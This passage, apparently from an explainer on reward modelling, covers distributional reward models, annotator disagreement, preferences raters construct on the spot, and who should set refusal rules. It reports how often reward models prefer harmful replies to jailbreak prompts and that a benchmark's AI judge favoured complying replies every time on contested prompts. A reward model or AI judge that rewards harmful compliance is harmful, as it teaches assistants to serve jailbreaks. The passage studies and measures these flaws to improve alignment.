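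They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model preferred it for 32.1% when ranking replies by their average scores, but for only 13.4% when using a very pessimistic estimate of each reply's score. With the pessimistic estimate, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

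Zhang, Wang and colleagues later improved the method by training on how strongly each annotator preferred a reply and on ties. Their distributional models scored 0.58 to 0.65 at detecting pairs of replies that divided annotators, which is better than guessing but not good enough for the models to replace asking several people.

### Agreement among models and among people

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their spread does not measure uncertainty from limited data, so it can remain large however many comparisons developers collect. An ensemble's spread usually shrinks as its members are trained on more of the same data. One spread can therefore be large while the other is small, as in these examples with three ensemble members.

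| Question | People who prefer the first reply | Members' predictions | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or short reply, thousands of labels | 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Truth or kind falsehood, no labels | 98% | 95%, 50%, 5% | 0.135 |
| New moral question, no labels | 50% | 95%, 50%, 5% | 0.135 |

In the first row, the models agree because they have all learned that people are divided, so mutual information is also zero. Majority voting can hide some of this division. If 60% of people prefer the first reply and developers keep only the majority verdict of five raters, the models learn that 68% prefer it.

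The ensemble cannot distinguish the falsehood in the second row from the moral question in the third. Asking one person would not help either, since their answer to the moral question would look as decisive as their answer about the falsehood. Asking five people would usually reveal the difference, because they would be unanimous 90% of the time about the falsehood and 6% about the moral question.

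### Answers that create a preference

So far, each rater has already had a view when asked. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this too, because it gives every reply a hidden score that exists before anyone asks. But suppose a patient's family asks the assistant to keep a diagnosis vague, and the rater has never thought about such a case. The rater reads two replies, feels some sympathy for the family, and picks the vaguer one after ten seconds.

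That choice is closer to a decision than to a report of a value. The same rater might have chosen differently after reading the patient's side first. Siththaranjan and colleagues' framework can represent this by treating reading order as hidden context, but the average over all orders is not obviously what the rater values. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. Searching for disagreement probably produces more constructed preferences than random sampling, because it tends to select cases unlike those people have already judged.

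Developers can look for answers that raters constructed on the spot by varying details that should not matter. They could randomly split raters into two groups and show both the same case, with the patient's position first for one group and the family's first for the other. If 70% choose the vague reply in one group and 40% in the other, many raters had no settled view.

A decision made on the spot still has some value. Judges and ethics committees often decide cases that nobody foresaw, and people can develop real convictions by thinking about such cases. But judges and committees hear reasons, take time and can revise their rulings. A learner that treats a ten-second choice as a measurement may extend it to thousands of families without any of these safeguards.

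### Recording the answer and choosing who decides

A rater may prefer the first reply because of a false belief, a minority taste, or a new decision, and a label that records only the preference does not show which. For factual questions, developers should also record what the rater believed, and keep the label out of training until someone has checked whether the belief is true. Whoever has the best evidence should settle the question, even if most raters disagree.

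When people want different things, developers should keep every rater's answer and how strongly each felt, instead of a majority vote. Each user can then choose things such as length, format and technical level without changing the replies other users get.

Refusals are different because they can affect other people, so somebody has to set a common rule. If nobody does, the behavior of a reward model or an automated judge becomes the rule by default. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 21 prompts in a chatbot benchmark where the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the reply that complied every time. A company could instead adopt an explicit policy, such as refusing whenever any rater sees a serious danger. That policy gives a cautious minority a veto, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences can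 be dangerous. They also note that raters may misreport their preferences to influence the result, which is a reason not to set such rules by counting labels.

The record of a new decision should include the reasons, the date and the person responsible. In the family's case, that person should hear from patients as well as relatives and clinicians. The developers should reopen the question if later raters reject the rule after having time to think.
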